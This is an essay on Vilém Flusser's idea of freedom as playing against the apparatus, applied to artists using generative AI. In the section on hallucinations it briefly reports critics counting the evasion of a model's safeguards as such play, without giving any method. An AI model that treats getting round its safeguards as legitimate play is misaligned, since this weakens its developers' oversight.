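# Vilém Flusser on freedom as playing against the apparatus

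## How an apparatus programs the people who use it

Vilém Flusser (1920–1991) was a Czech-born Brazilian philosopher who wrote about language, media and photography. He grew up in a Jewish family in Prague and fled to London in 1939, after the German occupation. His parents, sister and grandparents died in Nazi camps. He went on to Brazil, where he worked for a maker of radios and transistors and later taught philosophy. He returned to Europe in the early 1970s. According to the biography on the *Flusser Studies* journal's website, he settled in Provence in 1981 and died in a car accident after a lecture in Prague.

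In *Towards A Philosophy of Photography*, Flusser argued that devices such as the camera program the people who operate them. The book came out in German in May 1983 and in his own English version the following spring. *Für eine Philosophy of Caixa Preta*, Marc Lenot's history of the book's editions, quotes a July 1983 letter in which Flusser wrote that he had chiefly wanted to define two concepts, apparatus and program, and that photography had served as a pretext. Flusser happily let a friend retitle the 1985 Brazilian edition "Philosophy of the Black Box". He offers the book, which is short and has no bibliography, as a hypothesis. He supports its claims with definitions and everyday examples, and cites no studies of how people use cameras.

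Flusser uses "apparatus" to mean a device or system that simulates thought by combining symbols automatically. Cameras and government administrations are both examples.

### From tools to apparatuses

Flusser reaches this idea through a brief history of the things people make. A tool extends a part of the body and imitates it, as the hammer imitates the fist. People use tools to take things out of nature and give them a form that nature would be unlikely to produce. Flusser calls this "informing" an object, and it is what he means by work, which changes the world. Tools inform objects to different degrees. Scissors that cut an apple from a tree inform it very little, since the apple looks much the same afterwards, while a needle that turns hide into a shoe informs the leather a great deal.

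Machines are tools that engineers design with the help of scientific theory. They are faster than the old tools, but also larger and more expensive. Their arrival in the Industrial Revolution reversed the relation between people and equipment, making the machine the constant and the human being the variable. Before then, the craftsman stayed where he was, surrounded by his tools, and exchanged one for another. In the factory, the machine stays in place while the workers around it come and go.

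Flusser grants that the camera has much in common with industrial machines. It is a product of science, people act as a function of it, it serves hidden interests, and it simulates an organ, though he thinks that organ is the brain rather than the eye. But he holds that industrial categories miss the point, because a photographer does not work in the sense just given. The photographer produces, processes and stores symbols, as composers, accountants and administrators have always done. People read a budget or a musical score and act on it, rather than wearing it out as they do shoes. Apparatuses take over this kind of activity and change the meaning of the world.

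In Flusser's account, the green in a color photograph of a lawn comes only indirectly from the grass. Manufacturers make film according to a chemical theory of color, and the film turns that theory's concept of green into a green patch. Viewers overlook this and treat the photograph as a window. Flusser uses the term "technical image" for any image that an apparatus produces, and he thinks the more convincing the colors are, the better they hide their origin.

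Then there is automation, which he calls the essential feature. A painter has to attend to the brush, while a camera lays down the image by itself. "Automatic" means, for Flusser, independent of future human intervention, and he says that inventors built apparatuses precisely in order to keep people out of the process. If he is right, it is a mistake to start from what the user is trying to do, because the rules inside the device settle most of what happens and the user's share shrinks with each new model. (This is also why he rejects criticism aimed at the owners of apparatuses.)

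Flusser's definition of an apparatus is looser than it sounds. Automation alone cannot distinguish an apparatus from a machine, because an automatic loom also runs without a weaver, yet it makes cloth. The difference has to be that an apparatus handles symbols. Flusser also concedes that most apparatuses still need people, so he is probably best read as saying that they handle symbols with less and less human help.

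Apparatuses simulate a thin kind of thinking. Flusser traces it to Descartes, who, as Flusser reads him, pictured thought as combining clear and distinct concepts, like beads on an abacus. But the world is continuous and concepts have gaps between them, so they miss most of the world. An apparatus avoids this problem by staying within its own domain. Every possible photograph matches some combination of elements in the camera, so the camera's elements miss nothing in the universe of photographs. The drawback is that the photographs refer to the program and only very indirectly to the world.

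In a passage added to the German edition of 1989, Flusser called all apparatuses, including the camera, calculating machines and in this sense "artificial intelligences". Siegfried Zielinski, in *Afterword to a Birthday Lecture*, quotes a line from the same edition in which Flusser predicts that people will grow less and less competent at the thinking that apparatuses mechanize. Lenot, who collects Flusser's uses of the term "artificial intelligence" in *La caméra photographique est une intelligence artificielle*, warns that Flusser gave it several meanings, none of them today's.

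### The camera as a game

An ordinary camera's program is the set of elements and rules whose combinations fix everything the camera can produce, so it contains every photograph that the camera could ever take. Flusser says that the number of these photographs is large but finite. This is easy to check for a digital camera. A black-and-white picture of a million pixels, each with 256 possible shades of gray, can take 256^1,000,000 forms. That number has about 2.4 million digits, so nobody will ever get through all the possible pictures, but it is finite.

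Most photographs are near-copies of photographs that already exist, and Flusser sets these aside. A photographer in his strict sense looks for possibilities in the camera's program that nobody has yet realized, and each success leaves one fewer to find. Flusser compares this photographer to a chess player, who looks for new moves that the rules allow and has no interest in changing the wood of the board. The photographer likewise turns the camera this way and that, and looks through it at the world mainly to find out what else the camera can do. Flusser notes that the two also differ, because chess has simple rules but is hard to play well, while a camera is complicated inside but lets almost anyone take a good picture.

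For the game to last, the program must contain more possibilities than its players can exhaust. Flusser concludes that they cannot fully understand it either. The camera is a black box to the photographer, who knows what to feed it and how to make it produce pictures, but not what happens inside. Flusser calls a person in this position a functionary ("functionnaire" in his own English). He invokes Kafka in describing how the functionary dominates the apparatus from the outside, by controlling its input and output, but is at the mercy of its closed interior.

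Flusser's claim applies even to a camera repairer who understands the inside of a camera from 1983. Flusser calls the camera a relatively simple and transparent apparatus, but someone who knows every part of it still cannot survey all the pictures it can take, just as someone who knows all the rules of chess cannot survey all the games they allow.

A photographer chooses among options that the camera provides, such as near or far, a bird's-eye view or a child's, and a short exposure or a long one. Flusser calls this "programmed freedom". The photographer seems to be in charge because the camera carries out his choices, but he chooses only what it can do. Larger purposes are limited in the same way, because someone who hopes to make a political photograph has to translate "political" into viewpoints and settings that the camera offers. A photographer could build a new kind of camera, a possibility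 that Lenot notes Flusser added for the English version. Flusser replies that this person has stopped photographing and has joined the people who do the programming.

A device that limits what its users can do does not necessarily program them. A pianist cannot play the notes between the keys, and nobody concludes that the piano has programmed the pianist. Flusser's claim becomes interesting only if the program also shapes what people want, and his example of this is the amateur photographer. On a trip to Italy, the amateur stops wherever having the camera makes him want to take a picture, and his album afterwards records where the camera was and what it did there. Without the camera he feels blind. Many people who have traveled with a phone will recognize this, but it is a sketch of one type of user, and Flusser does not ask how many people fit it. The philosopher Polona Tratnik argues in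 *Art as Acting Against the Program of the Apparatus* that because everyone who buys the camera gets the same program, the photographer begins to look more like a roulette player than an individual creator.

Flusser wrote about the functionary long before he wrote about the camera. Lenot traces the concept of the apparatus back to an essay on the functionary that Flusser published in a São Paulo newspaper in 1965. The word "functionary" suggests an official at a desk, but the holiday photographer is a harmless example of the same relation to an apparatus. The darkest example is Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In *The Relationship between Vilém Flusser and Günther Anders in Media Studies*, Alessandro Martinisi quotes a late remark in which Flusser called Eichmann "a machine in human form".

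### Chance, information and feedback

Flusser completes his definition of a program by asking how a fully automatic one would run, without a human player. He compares it to a game of dice. Nobody can foresee the next throw, but in the long run one throw in six shows a one. Similarly, every combination in the program turns up by chance, and must turn up sooner or later. This holds for any outcome with a fixed probability p above zero on each independent try, because the probability of avoiding it n times is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. For a given face of a die, that probability is about 16 percent after ten throws and about one in 9,000 after fifty. Flusser's own example is nuclear war, which he says will eventually happen by accident if it is in the program of some apparatus.

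That conclusion holds only if the program stays the same and runs for long enough. People can redesign an apparatus or switch it off, and the wait may be absurdly long. A device that filled in the million gray pixels at random would eventually produce any given portrait, but it would need 256^1,000,000 attempts on average. Flusser says "in the longer run" without considering how long that is. Over any period that matters, a program with many possibilities realizes only a tiny fraction of them, mostly the likelier ones.

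Flusser defines information as an improbable configuration and redundancy as the repetition of what is probable. He draws on the physical idea of entropy, the tendency of things left to themselves to drift toward more probable arrangements. Human beings resist this drift by producing improbable arrangements and storing them, and the shoe was an early example. A photograph is informative when it shows something in a way people have not seen before, so a new subject is not enough. Flusser calls the new pictures printed in newspapers every day redundant because readers expect them and would be more surprised to find the same newspaper on the breakfast table every morning.

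Flusser holds that even these redundant pictures affect the people who look at them, because photographs serve as models for behavior. For example, a viewer who sees a toothbrush on a poster fears cavities and buys a toothbrush to ward them off. He could look up cavities in an encyclopedia, but he would buy the toothbrush whatever he read there. People's responses then go back to the apparatus as feedback, which its makers use to improve the next version. Camera companies learn from how customers photograph and from tests in the specialist press, and they make the next model cheaper, smaller and more automatic. More people then take more photographs, and the companies learn from those as well.

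Flusser sometimes describes this circuit as if the camera's program intended to realize its possibilities, to use a photographer to do so, and to use society to improve itself. Lenot reports that Jean Arrouye, a French specialist in images who translated a chapter in 1986, complained to Flusser that in French "intention" cannot be applied to an apparatus. The complaint was fair, and elsewhere in the book Flusser himself insists that programming is stupid, automatic and unintentional. The account makes better sense that way. Nobody has to plan the circuit, because manufacturers keep what sells and people buy what the pictures around them have made attractive.

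Companies study their customers, but to claim that a poster determines what people do, whatever else they know, goes much further. The toothbrush example is a poor test of that claim, because a well-informed person has good reason to buy a toothbrush. In Flusser's account, every program serves a higher one. The camera's program serves the photographic industry's, which serves the wider economy's, and so on with no highest program, so the programmers are functionaries too.

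## Why Flusser says freedom is playing against the apparatus

If even the programmers are functionaries, it is hard to see who could be free. In the last chapter of *Towards A Philosophy of Photography*, Flusser defines photographs as images that automatic, programmed apparatuses make and distribute in a game of chance. He says nobody can accept this definition, because it leaves no room for human freedom. He considers this an advantage, since a definition people want to disprove gives philosophy a place to start.

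### From causes to chance

Flusser holds that every philosophy is ultimately about freedom. The question used to be how people could be free if everything has a cause. He reduces the traditional answers to the claim that the causes of what people do are so complex, and the effects so hard to foresee, that people can behave as if nothing determined them. He admits that this is a drastic simplification. Many philosophers have answered instead that an act can have causes and still be free, provided it comes from the person's own wishes.

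Apparatuses raise a different problem, because their programs run by chance and nothing improbable lasts. Flusser thinks people have begun to picture the whole universe like this. In this picture, the universe starts with the big bang, which he compares to the input of an apparatus, works through its possibilities by accident, and ends in heat death, when it has used them all. So he asks where freedom could fit if everything happens by chance and comes to nothing.

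In a world of causes, people may feel free because they don't know the causes. This traditional answer doesn't work in a world of chance, because nobody feels free just because they can't predict a die. Pointlessness, which Flusser calls "absurd", now threatens freedom more than compulsion does. A free act would have to give a purpose to something that would otherwise merely happen.

### The photographers' four answers

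Flusser looks for such acts among photographers because he thinks they already live as most people soon will. They handle symbols rather than goods, a camera governs their movements, and what they produce has no value in itself. Yet they do not seem to find this absurd, and Flusser wants to know the basis for their belief that they act freely.

He finds four answers. People can outwit an apparatus, because it is stupid and has no plan. They can smuggle human intentions into its program. They can also force it to produce something nobody could have foreseen, which makes the result informative in his sense. Finally, they can hold the apparatus and its products in contempt and concentrate on information. He probably means that photographers don't value the camera or the print for its own sake.

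Flusser quotes no photographers, and he says they would give these answers only under the pressure of philosophical analysis. Otherwise, they might say they make art, contribute to science or serve a political cause. The four answers are therefore his interpretation of what photographers do. It is hard to test because he has explained in advance why photographers might not recognize it.

Flusser draws on these answers to define freedom as a strategy for making chance and necessity serve human intention or, more briefly, as "playing against the apparatus". Having a strategy distinguishes freedom from an automatic program, which Flusser says follows none. Lenot, in *Flusser and Photographers, Photographers and Flusser*, traces the pairing of chance and necessity to the biologist Jacques Monod, whose 1970 book *Chance and Necessity* Flusser owned in German.

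Flusser's glossary defines play as an activity that is its own purpose. Lenot suggests that the idea of play suited Flusser, who had left two dictatorships and was more inclined to evasion than to direct confrontation. The critic Adrian Martin, whom Lenot cites, finds even "subvert" too strong for what Flusser has in mind and prefers "outwit".

Many English readers know a narrower version of the formula, "Freedom is playing against the camera." It comes from the English text published in 2000. According to Lenot's history of the editions, this text is Anthony Mathews's translation of the 1989 German edition, and it replaced Flusser's own English version. The German word *Apparat* can mean a camera or any other kind of apparatus. "Camera" fits the surrounding pages about photographers, but it obscures how broad Flusser's claim is. He offers photography as a model of freedom for a whole society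 that lives among apparatuses, and he says that the photographic ones are not the most dangerous.

### What experimental photographers do

Most photographers are not free in this sense. They think of photography as a new way of making traditional pictures, and so, Flusser says, they have missed the revolution that the camera began. The exceptions are those he calls experimental photographers. They know that image, apparatus, program and information are the problems they have to deal with, and they deliberately try to put something in the picture that the program did not provide for.

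Flusser names no experimental photographers in the book, but Lenot has collected cases. The closest to Flusser is the German photographer Andreas Müller-Pohle, his friend and publisher. For a series called *Transformance*, Müller-Pohle took 10,000 photographs while constantly moving and without looking through the viewfinder. He looked at them only after developing them, then chose some to keep. In an introduction to the series, Flusser explained that a camera prescribes looking first and then pressing the button, and that Müller-Pohle had reversed this order. The fit between the series and Flusser's theory is less impressive than it seems, because the two men had known each other since 1981 and Flusser's ideas strongly influenced Müller-Pohle's work.

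Jean-François Lecourt breaks a different rule. He fires a gun or a bow at a closed camera, or at a pinhole camera, which has no lens. Light enters through the hole the shot makes, and the film or paper inside records Lecourt shooting, along with the damage. An ordinary camera has an opening that its maker designed, and the photographer normally stands behind it and stays out of the picture. Lenot connects this work with a 1975 essay in which Flusser imagined a camera that would show photographers to themselves as they made their decisions, though he did not know how anyone could build one.

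Thu Van Tran and Indira Tatiana Cruz intervene at the printing stage by deliberately leaving their prints unfixed. Fixing is the chemical step that stops the paper from reacting to light, so an unfixed picture keeps changing after the photographer has finished with it. This breaks the rule that a photograph should last. Their work is an awkward case for Flusser, because he lists the wish to preserve the picture for as long as possible among the photographer's basic intentions.

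Flusser adds that even experimental photographers do not fully grasp what they are doing. They know they are playing against the camera, but not that they are working on the question of how anyone can be free among apparatuses. He thinks philosophy has to make this explicit before other people can use photography as a model. Lenot's research partly fits Flusser's view of these photographers. Of the roughly one hundred photographers he studied, most of them European or North American, few had read Flusser, and some had little to say about why they worked as they did. A simpler explanation is that they are interested in photography rather than in Flusser's question about freedom.

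### Exhausting the program or exceeding it

Flusser describes the photographer's achievement in two ways that seem to conflict. Early in the book, he says the photographer tries to exhaust the camera's program. Later, he says an informative photograph breaks out of the program, and the glossary defines a photographer as someone who tries to make photographs containing information that is not in the program. But if the program contains every photograph the camera can take, nobody can use the camera to take one that the program lacks.

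Müller-Pohle's pictures illustrate the problem. However strange they look, he took them with an ordinary camera, so they were in its program from the start. Lecourt comes closer to exceeding the program, because his bullet changes the camera. But if building a new camera counts as programming rather than photographing, making a new opening with a gun may count as programming too. On a strict reading, then, photographers can't exceed the program without ceasing to be photographers.

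The argument works better if "program", in the later passages, means what the camera's design and its users' habits make likely. A photographer can then exceed the program by taking a possible picture that nobody expected. Flusser seems to have thought this way at times. In a 1991 text that Lenot quotes, he wrote that the camera was the only image-making instrument whose potential people had fully exploited. A camera can take far too many pictures for that to be true of all of them, but it might be true of the kinds of picture that photographers had thought worth taking.

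A weakness of this reading is that it makes playing against the apparatus a matter of degree. Around 1970, the conceptual photographers Ugo Mulas, John Hilliard and Jan Dibbets made works by varying settings such as aperture, exposure time and focus. Lenot includes them among the pioneers but insists that experiment means much more than varying the settings within the rules. If what counts is how unexpected the result is, no sharp line separates experiment from varying the settings.

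### Why rarity is not enough

Producing rare pictures does not by itself make a photographer free. An example, which is not Flusser's, shows why. Suppose a camera takes pictures by itself, with its settings and direction changing at random, and each exposure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a certain kind of picture.

Toister (2020) reads Flusser's concept of information as drawing on Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory of communication. Shannon measured the information in an outcome by its improbability. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the rare picture, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any one exposure, carries about 10 bits. That makes it about as surprising as ten heads in a row from a fair coin. But a camera left running with no one there will probably still produce it. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about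 63 percent, in 1,000 exposures and more than 99 percent in 5,000.

The picture contains the same 10 bits of information whether it came from the unattended camera or from a photographer who worked for weeks to get it. Flusser similarly accepts that a word processor combining words by chance would, given long enough, produce the same information as writers do. So an improbable result is a sign of freedom only if chance has also served somebody's intention. For example, a photographer could arrange the exposures to make the picture more likely, or could recognize it among the thousand and show it to other people.

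Müller-Pohle left the taking of the pictures to chance and exercised his judgment afterwards, by recognition. Flusser praised the result as "a deliberate, creative informing of the accidental products of apparatus". But judging pictures afterwards is a fairly weak kind of control, since, as Flusser notes in the book, a photographer who selects from a series is still choosing among separate images the apparatus has delivered.

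The example also affects how critics can judge photographs. Flusser wants them to ask how far the photographer has made the camera serve his intentions, how far the camera has deflected them, and by what methods. If an accident can produce the same picture, critics cannot answer these questions from one photograph. Flusser comes close to saying so when he writes that only a series of photographs can show what the photographer intended. Critics would usually also need to know how the photographer made the series, as they do with Müller-Pohle.

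### Where a contrary intention comes from

Flusser's argument now depends on the photographer's intentions, which under "programmed freedom" follow the camera's program. Elsewhere in the book, however, he says the photographer has his own intentions: to turn his ideas about the world into images, to offer these to other people as models, and to live on in their memory. For Flusser, the best photographs are those in which these intentions overcome the program, but he does not explain how a photographer whose wishes follow the program comes to have wishes that oppose it.

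Flusser provides some material for an answer when he discusses the people who look at photographs. He says that the functionary has learned to read and write and can therefore think critically about causes and effects. The functionary suppresses this ability in order to function, but still has it. A photographer's resistance could likewise come from an education that did not involve cameras. Someone who grew up among painters, for instance, might want things from a photograph that they had not learned to want by using a camera.

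In Flusser's account, the camera is only one apparatus among many, so a wish that opposes the camera's program may come from another program, as when galleries reward photographers for looking rebellious. He offers no way to tell such a wish from a free one. He could have followed the philosophers who think a caused act can be free, and argued that the origin of a wish does not matter as long as the person has examined it and stands by it. That would explain why he cares so much about whether photographers know what they are doing.

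In practice, Flusser takes human intention for granted. When he defines a program, he explicitly sets aside human intervention and the struggle between programs and human intentions, so he already assumes that the struggle exists. Lenot quotes a similar passage from the English edition of Flusser's *Post-History*. Describing himself in 1966, Flusser wrote that he was not free but a functionary of programs alien to him, and added, "I must rebel. Can I rebel? I believe I can." The photography book describes what rebellion would look like, but it gives little more reason than this to believe people are capable of it.

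In *Humanization of Objects and Objectification of Humans*, Sangwoo Park, who teaches aesthetics at Seoul National University, disputes Flusser's claim that apparatuses program people so thoroughly. Park agrees that a camera breaks up the photographer's movements into separate steps. He does not believe that photographs do the same to everyone who lives among them, or that a person's thoughts and actions reduce to the series of photographs they have seen. He also asks how film and television, which viewers experience as a continuous flow, could break up anyone's thinking. He attributes the claims he rejects to an "excessive theoretical ambition" that makes Flusser's thought schematic.

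The best reply to Park is that Flusser's picture of complete programming is an idealization, like the frictionless surfaces of elementary physics. Flusser reached it by leaving out human intervention, and then told his readers that they could not accept it. This reply works for his definition of a program, but not for everything Park criticizes. Flusser also says that the world of photographs turns people into automatons, and that anyone can observe this at bank counters and in supermarkets. Those are claims about actual people, and he gives very little evidence for them.

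If Park is right, Flusser's free photographer becomes easier to understand, because people who are only partly programmed can have wishes of their own. But playing against the apparatus then looks too narrow as a definition of freedom, because such people could also act freely in ways that have little to do with apparatuses, such as by keeping a difficult promise. It would be the kind of freedom people have while using an apparatus.

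### A narrow freedom

Amos Morris-Reich, in *Retreat from Nihilism*, also finds this freedom narrow, and he calls it essentially negative because it exists only as a response to a much stronger order. He contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's view that people are free when they give the law to themselves. In Flusser's account, the law comes from outside and people can at most resist it. Morris-Reich compares them to partisans fighting an organized army in territory it holds, who can disturb the army for a while but cannot hope to defeat it.

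Morris-Reich traces this idea to books Flusser wrote in Brazil long before he turned to photography. In *The History of the Devil* (1965), Flusser calls necessity the logical condition of freedom and describes freedom as "the breaking of the unbreakable chains", which he admits is absurd. In *Language and Reality* (1963), he argues that a lack of rules does not make people free, because in a chaos of chance nobody can predict what a choice will lead to. Morris-Reich thinks these early books come close to nihilism, the view that life has no meaning and that nothing can be known. He reads Flusser's later account of freedom as a retreat from that position, though he offers the connection as a historian's intuition.

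The passage about chance is hard to reconcile with the photography book. In 1963, Flusser thought a choice was free only if people could predict its results, but twenty years later he treated unforeseeable results as one of the signs of freedom. The two views are consistent only if the photographer controls something other than the picture itself. Müller-Pohle could not predict any of his 10,000 photographs, but he knew which rule he was breaking and he decided which pictures to keep.

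Morris-Reich recognizes that "negative" does not fully describe Flusser's idea of freedom. A successful poem or photograph can become a new possibility for other people, which enlarges the language or medium its maker resisted. In *Language and Reality*, Flusser says that poetry creates freedom by imposing new rules and concepts on language. A poet who does this makes law as well as resisting it, which brings Flusser closer to Kant than Morris-Reich's contrast suggests. They still differ because Flusser's poet needs an existing language to work against.

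## How artists and users play against generative AI

Generative models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of data to produce new text, images or sound, usually in response to a written request called a prompt. Critics who apply Flusser's ideas to these models treat the model as the apparatus, the prompt as its input and the user as the functionary. Many of these critics appear in *Vilém Flusser and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a special issue of Flusser Studies with 29 contributions by theorists and artists.

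### How well the comparison fits

An image generator is a black box to its users, and it is more automatic than a camera because they do not have to go anywhere or look at anything. In *Jouer contre l'IA*, Martin nevertheless calls it a mistake, or at least an approximation, to treat generated images as descendants of photography. A camera records the scene in front of it, while a generator arranges pixels according to statistical patterns in pictures that people have made and labeled. In Flussera Robionica's 2024 book *A Piece of Artificial Intelligence*, the artist Anne Braune-Vásquez speaks of a "double black box". The first is the camera, and the second is the generator that takes in its pictures.

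The comparison with the camera is weakest on who writes the program. A camera's engineers decide what each part does, whereas the developers of a generative model choose the data and the training method, and the training then sets the huge quantity of numbers that determine the output. Philipson, Lenot and Geuer point out in *Hallucinations techno-imaginaires* that engineers cannot precisely control what goes on inside, especially how correlations form across the data. Nobody knows a large model the way Flusser's camera repairer could know every part of a camera. Müller-Pohle, who now makes pictures with AI, calls such systems "super black boxes" whose "processes are not just hidden, they are unpredictable", a description that Lenot, in *Introduction*, picks out from a review of his latest book.

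Flusser's talk of probability also applies more literally to models that learn from data, because training directly changes how likely a model is to produce a given picture. For a given prompt, some pictures come up often and others almost never. Playing against a model would then mean getting a picture that is improbable for that model and that also serves somebody's intention.

How strongly models favor the conventional is less clear than critics suggest. Philipson and his co-authors say that generative systems tend toward homogeneity, but they do not measure it, for instance by comparing many generated images with pictures that people made from the same brief. The special issue offers examples instead. Lenot describes a video by the artist Achim Mohné, who gave a generator the Brothers Grimm's 1812 text of "Little Red Riding Hood" section by section, without directions about style. The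 results had the soft light, gloomy forest and idealized figures of nineteenth-century illustration. Mohné did find a default, but anybody would expect that style for a fairy tale, so it is weak evidence about generated images in general.

The prompt also changes the user's job. Flusser's photographer had to translate a word like "political" into viewpoints and settings, whereas the user of a generator can type the word and leave the translation to the model. This is convenient, but it removes many of the choices through which a photographer could do something unexpected.

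Braune-Vásquez ran into this difficulty when she tried to play against AI as an ordinary user. She asked the chatbot ChatGPT how to do it, and it gave her a list of games, then general advice about creativity and openness. She then asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for "an authentic photograph". It produced a black-and-white picture of children in a meadow whose faces and bodies seemed to melt. Getting such faulty pictures felt like beating the AI at its own game. But the system is made to generate images, so she decided she was still playing with it rather than against it. She ends unsure whether she has found a way to play against it. Her doubt seems right. The picture would be extraordinary as a photograph, but melting faces may have been quite common for that early model, and she had not been trying to get them.

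### Working on the prompt

The French artist Lionel Bayol-Thémines was more persistent. For his project *AI-Generated*, he submitted the same prompt to the image generator Craiyon thousands of times and eventually got aberrant images. Philipson and colleagues explain that the model had to keep producing new pictures and eventually went astray. That would require the model to keep track of its earlier pictures. If it handled each request separately, as image generators normally do, the aberrant pictures were rare results that appeared because he made thousands of attempts, like the rare picture from the unattended camera.

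Repetition can therefore produce improbable pictures, but the intention has to come from the wording of the prompt, which Lenot says was careful, and from the artist's choice of which pictures to keep. Bayol-Thémines opposes the normal way of using a generator, in which people stop at the first picture that satisfies them and never see the improbable ones.

Bayol-Thémines later moved to models he could install on his own computer. In *The darkroom*, he compares a photographer's darkroom with a model's latent space, the numerical space in which the model forms an image before it becomes visible. For *Beyond the Code* (2025), he used the pre-trained model SDXL, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. He changes the number of steps, the amount of noise removed, the algorithm that removes it, and a scale that balances the prompt against the model's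 own tendencies. He wants "an in-between of the image", something that has not settled into a conventional picture.

This gives Bayol-Thémines more control over how the picture goes wrong than repetition did. He also escapes what he calls the censorship of online models, which removes one layer of the program. But the model's training is unchanged, and the software offers everyone the settings he varies. Lenot's point about conceptual photographers, that experiment means much more than varying the settings, also counts against this work. The best defense is that he uses the settings to prevent a finished picture, although they exist to help users get one.

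Other artists want a picture that looks ordinary but shows something the model does not readily produce. In 2023 the artist Seumboy Vrainom asked the image generator Midjourney for an African woman fighting a French colonizer. According to Martin, he got exoticized and sexualized pictures of women alone. He rewrote the prompt several times until he had a black-and-white image of a Black woman punching a white man. In the title, he identified them as Guimbi Sankara and the young colonial officer Charles Archinard. He published a video of the steps on Instagram.

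The Brazilian artist Mayara Ferrão published a series there in April 2024 whose title means roughly "Album of Unforgettings". It looks like a collection of nineteenth-century family photographs, with scratches, creases and stains. The pictures show Black women kissing, marrying, expecting children and enjoying one another's company. Ferrão needed many trials to get the generator to produce happy Black people in a nineteenth-century setting.

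Martin calls this practice counterfactualization, a term she takes from a 2024 article by the artist Gregory Chatonsky and the theorist Antonio Somaini. It means using a model to create pasts that could have existed, including archives that are missing because nobody documented certain people or because somebody destroyed the records. Martin compares it to counterfactual history, in which historians ask what would have followed if some event had gone differently. They want to show that things did not have to happen as they did, not to replace the accepted account. Vrainom and Ferrão similarly present their images as fiction.

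Of all the works in this section, Vrainom's probably comes closest to passing Flusser's test. He decided what he wanted before he began, and the failed attempts are some evidence that the picture was improbable for the model. His video also shows how far the apparatus deflected his intention and how he brought it back, which is what Flusser wanted critics to ask about photographs. The artists' difficulties do not establish Martin's further inference that such images are absent, or nearly absent, from the training data. The data may include some that the model rarely draws on, and a company's filters could make a violent scene hard to obtain.

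But an advertising designer may also rewrite a prompt twenty times to get the right picture of a bottle on a beach, and few people would call that playing against the apparatus. The difference must be in what the artist opposes. Vrainom and Ferrão work against the model's learned links between words and pictures, such as the link between "African woman" and a lone exotic figure. They rely on the model for everything else, including its ability to imitate old photographs.

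Martin discusses a harder case, a clip from February 2025 in which Donald Trump and Elon Musk appear at a luxury resort built in Gaza. She finds it obscene and thinks it makes violence acceptable by turning it into spectacle. Yet the clip is openly fictional, like Ferrão's album, and nobody would expect such a scene to come about by accident. If improbability and intention were enough for free play, the clip would qualify. It could be excluded on the basis of what Chatonsky calls an "aesthetic by default", which comes from using generators without reflection and repeats what everybody already knows. On that view, the scene is new but the way of picturing it is redundant. This is a reasonable use of Flusser's distinction, but the verdict then depends on which features of a picture the critic chooses to compare.

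### Working on the training data

Some artists intervene earlier, by choosing a model's training data. In 2020 Minne Atairu began *Igùn*, a project about the Kingdom of Benin, in what is now Nigeria. The kingdom's royal bronze casters had to stop work after British forces invaded in 1897 and looted thousands of sculptures and other objects, which museums now call the Benin Bronzes. Atairu collected photographs of these objects from digitized museum collections and from books published between 1899 and 1917, and trained an image-generating algorithm on them. The resulting figures suggest what the casters' tradition might have become, without copying any existing object. Atairu 3D-printed one of them as a sculpture.

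Nora Al-Badri did something similar with Mesopotamian objects in *Babylonian Vision*, also from 2020. She needed pictures of about 10,000 objects from Western museums, and she reports that she bypassed the curators' permission procedures because they were too complicated and expensive at that scale. She used a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces images and the other distinguishes them from real examples, so that the first gradually gets better at imitation. Critics usually object that nobody can trace which pictures went into a model, but Martin notes that, paradoxically, this opacity helped Al-Badri weaken the museums' control over images of their collections.

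Flusser might have said that neither artist is playing against an apparatus. He thought that a photographer who builds a new camera has joined the programmers, and choosing the data for a model looks like programming. But using a learned program is hard to distinguish from programming it. Atairu and Al-Badri used existing learning methods and changed what the methods learned. This fits another answer Flusser attributed to photographers, that people can smuggle human intentions into an apparatus's program.

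Improbability is the harder part of the test to apply. A model trained on Benin Bronzes produces things that look like Benin Bronzes, so Atairu's figures are the likely result for that model. They are improbable only compared with something else, such as the museum record or the output of a general-purpose generator. Flusser's idea of information always depends on such a comparison, but he could leave it vague for the camera because everyone who bought one got the same program. An artist who makes her own model has to say whose expectations she is upsetting, and in Al-Badri's case they are mainly the museums'.

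Nouf Aljowaysir, a Saudi artist who moved to the United States at 13, removed pictures instead of collecting them. *Absent Intelligence* describes her search for images of the places where her ancestors lived, because her family had almost no photographs. Most of what she found came from European travelers and commercial studios, which often staged scenes of dancing or hookah smoking for Western buyers. She ran the archive photographs through computer-vision systems, which identify what a picture contains. The systems often failed to recognize veiled women as women, and they labeled several Bedouin figures "soldier", "army" or "military uniform".

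For *Salaf* ("Ancestors"), Aljowaysir used software to cut the stereotyped people out of photographs in a Getty Museum collection. She trained a model on the emptied pictures, which she calls an "absent dataset", and used it to generate new images. Few people would think of making portraits with nobody in them. She clearly opposes the habit of representing the Arab world through these figures, both in the archive and in the systems that learn from it. But the photographers also chose the settings and compositions, and those remain. Her dataset shows another way to train a model, but it leaves the commercial systems that mislabeled the Bedouin unchanged.

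### Using errors as evidence

Developers call a false or nonsensical output a hallucination. Philipson and colleagues dislike the word because it makes a defect sound like a charming human quirk, but they find the errors useful. They argue that a hallucination can expose a model's statistical biases and the norms built into it, just as an experimental photographer can reveal the hidden assumptions built into a camera. They also count getting past a model's safeguards as playing against the apparatus, although this alone does not give the result a worthwhile purpose.

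Their most developed example is *Primitive Diversity* (2025), an 80-minute film by the German director Alexander Kluge made entirely of AI-generated images. It imitates magic-lantern shows and the earliest cinema, but the past it shows never existed, and it includes elephants with two heads or six legs. Kluge edits these shots, which another filmmaker would have thrown away, into a series of fragments without a continuous story or stable characters. The errors may have been accidental, but he chose to keep and arrange them, so the film meets the test in the same way as Müller-Pohle's *Transformance*.

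In *Meta-Acervos and New Interpretations Emerging from Error*, Hersan, Hosni and Beiguelman study mistakes made by a system that searches pictures rather than generating them. Meta-Acervos is a website, launched in October 2025, for exploring drawings and paintings from Brazilian museums. When a user types a word, an object detector marks regions of each picture and checks how well they match the word. A search for "ox" picked out the torso of King João VI of Portugal in an 1802 portrait. A search for "hands" returned an epaulette and, fairly often, feet. In a 1914 work by Honoré Marius Bérard, the detector mistook circles and lines for birds.

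The detector's confusion of hands with feet suggests that it relies on the general shape of the ends of limbs. But Hersan and colleagues chose the examples to make the errors visible and give no error rate, so their essay doesn't show how typical the mistakes are. Finding the causes would take further tests, such as altering one detail of a painting at a time and repeating the search.

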